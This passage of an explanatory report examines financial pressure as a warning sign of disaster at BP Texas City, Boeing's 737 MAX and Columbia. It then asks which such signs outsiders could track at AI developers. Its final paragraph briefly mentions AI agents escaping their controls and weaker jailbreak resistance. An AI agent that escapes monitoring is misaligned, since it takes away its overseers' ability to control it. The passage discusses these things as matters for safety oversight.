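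The evidence linking the danger to cost-cutting was in BP's internal documents, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) quotes. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. One refinery manager thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. In 2002 an internal analysis found that maintenance spending at Texas City had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and attributed the refinery's poor condition to the cuts. In late 2004 BP asked for another 25% cut, and the Texas City manager got less than half of it reversed.

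The Texas City refinery made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery. The pressure came from cost targets at a rich company, so an outsider looking for a struggling business would have missed it.

Some internal figures were also misleading. In 2004 the refinery reported its lowest ever personal injury rate, and BP's executives decided not to intervene because that rate had improved. But a low rate of slips and falls is weak evidence about the risk of an explosion. Maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

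BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a spokesperson said BP's own investigation had not named funding decisions as a root cause. The Chemical Safety Board's account is more convincing because it relies heavily on what BP staff wrote before the explosion.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In its 2020 report, the House Transportation Committee partly blamed financial pressure to compete with a more efficient plane from Airbus. By that account, Boeing was both racing a competitor and in need of sales. Like BP, Boeing was not short of cash, having made over $10 billion in profit in 2018.

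Before the first 737 MAX crash, outsiders knew that Boeing had launched the plane in response to Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots would need little new training. They also knew that Boeing had raised 737 production from 42 planes a month to 52. In the summer of 2018, newspapers reported that unfinished planes were piling up around the factory.

Investigators found much more specific evidence. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so Boeing stood to lose $150 million if that training was required. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, had warned in June 2018 that exhausted staff were making mistakes, and recommended stopping the production line. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who carried out safety checks on the regulator's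 behalf reported undue pressure.

The best-known internal message is weaker evidence than the Southwest contract, which attached a sum of money to a particular safety decision. In 2017 a Boeing employee wrote that the plane was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". The message shows contempt for colleagues but doesn't indicate what Boeing would have done under less financial pressure.

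After the first crash, outsiders also knew about the software, but not about the US aviation regulator's December 2018 estimate that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software.

### The space shuttle Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blamed years of tight budgets and pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA, a government agency, couldn't go bankrupt, but its managers had to keep the shuttles flying with less money.

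The financial pressure on NASA's shuttle programme was public. Congress set NASA's budget, and the programme's share had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, a former chair of NASA's safety advisory panel, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety, though he was more concerned about later years than about the next few flights.

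Outsiders couldn't see the decisions managers made during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. NASA had given managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline for launching a section of the space station. Still, money can't fully explain why NASA didn't get the pictures, because they would have cost very little. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

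### The signs that recur

| Sign | Texas City | 737 MAX | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred maintenance or repairs | Managers knew a level gauge was faulty but restarted the unit without repairing it | Unfinished jobs followed planes down the assembly line | NASA cancelled or delayed safety upgrades |
| Cut training | BP reduced operator training and didn't buy simulators | Boeing resisted simulator training for pilots | Mission managers had little practice with emergencies after launch |
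| Overruled engineers or safety advice | BP ignored advice to have a second operator present at start-ups | An engineer said managers had rejected a backup airspeed system because of cost | Managers did not pursue requests for pictures |
| Shrinking inspection | The refinery cut its inspection staff | The regulator left more checks to Boeing's own employees | NASA cut the number of mandatory government inspections |
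| Money tied to targets | BP dropped a measure of major-accident prevention from its bonus formula | Boeing owed a discount if pilots needed simulator training | NASA's main contractor kept a share of any cost savings |

The bonus formula may have affected how much safety work the Texas City refinery completed. The refinery aimed to complete 90% of its tasks for preventing major accidents. It completed 95% in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, after BP had removed the completion rate from the formula. The manager responsible for those tasks said the rate had fallen since the change.

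### Why the signs predict few accidents

Investigators look for warning signs after a disaster has happened. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the Chemical Safety Board interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. A search that thorough would probably find alarming emails at many refineries that never exploded. BP had ordered cuts at all its refineries, and an independent panel later found serious safety weaknesses at all five of its US refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale.

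Even a warning written before an accident can seem more predictive than it was. Eight days before the explosion, a Texas City business plan listed as a key risk that someone would be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. But the refinery had had 23 deaths in 30 years, an average of one every 16 months, so another was likely even if nothing had got worse. A safety manager came closer to predicting the explosion, writing in early 2005 that the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger".

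Suppose that ten out of 1,000 refineries have a major accident over five years. The table shows how many of them had been deferring maintenance (all figures are invented).

| | Accident | No accident | Share with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred maintenance | 9 | 291 | 3% |
| Kept up with maintenance | 1 | 699 | 0.14% |
| All refineries | 10 | 990 | 1% |

Nine of the ten accidents were at refineries that had deferred maintenance, but 291 of the 300 refineries that deferred maintenance (97%) had no accident. An investigator who studied only the accidents would miss those 291, and an outsider who predicted a disaster at all 300 would be wrong about them. Deferred maintenance is still a useful sign because refineries that defer it are 21 times as likely to have an accident as the others, so a regulator with few inspectors should send them to those refineries first.

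Several signs together predict accidents better than one does, though not as well as an observer might expect. If six of the ten refineries with accidents and 30 of the others had all five signs in the earlier table, the risk at a refinery with all five would be 6 in 36, or 17%. A single budget cut can lead to deferred maintenance, less training and fewer inspections at once, so these three signs are not independent warnings.

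A warning sign can be good evidence of financial pressure even if it rarely predicts an accident. A refinery that puts off repairs to meet a budget has made a safety decision for financial reasons, whether or not an accident follows.

### Which signs outsiders could see at an AI developer

The closest AI equivalent of deferred maintenance is a known fault that a developer leaves in place when it releases a model. Developers disclose some of these faults in system cards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2's weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Outsiders can check whether the same faults reappear in later cards.

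Outsiders can also partly track inspection by counting the outside testers named in each system card and how many days they had to test. Those testers need the developer's permission, so a developer could reduce outside testing without breaking any rule. OSHA, by contrast, can get a warrant if a refinery refuses to let its inspectors in.

As a listed company, Anthropic must explain each year how it pays its top executives, so outsiders will be able to check whether the executives' bonuses depend on revenue, safety or neither. The bonuses of the managers who schedule safety tests will probably stay private.

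Cut training and overruled engineers have no regular public counterpart. Outsiders learn about such things mainly from leaks, lawsuits and people who resign.

AI also lacks the records that made the statistical studies possible. US airlines must report their accidents, and regulators know how many flights each one makes, so Rose could calculate accident rates. AI developers report serious incidents to California in confidence. From 2027 the state must publish summaries of these reports, but without company names, so researchers won't be able to tell whether the developers under the most financial pressure had the most incidents. Rose also had 726 yearly observations. At one observation per developer per year, the nine developers graded by the Future of Life Institute would take about 80 years to produce that many.

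Near misses would provide more data. Rose also studied hazardous incidents that caused no serious harm, which were about 29 times as common as accidents. At small airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, a much clearer result than the one for accidents. But at large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines may report more of their incidents. The same problem would affect a count of AI incidents. A developer that reported no escapes like those of OpenAI's agents might have safer agents or might be monitoring them less closely.
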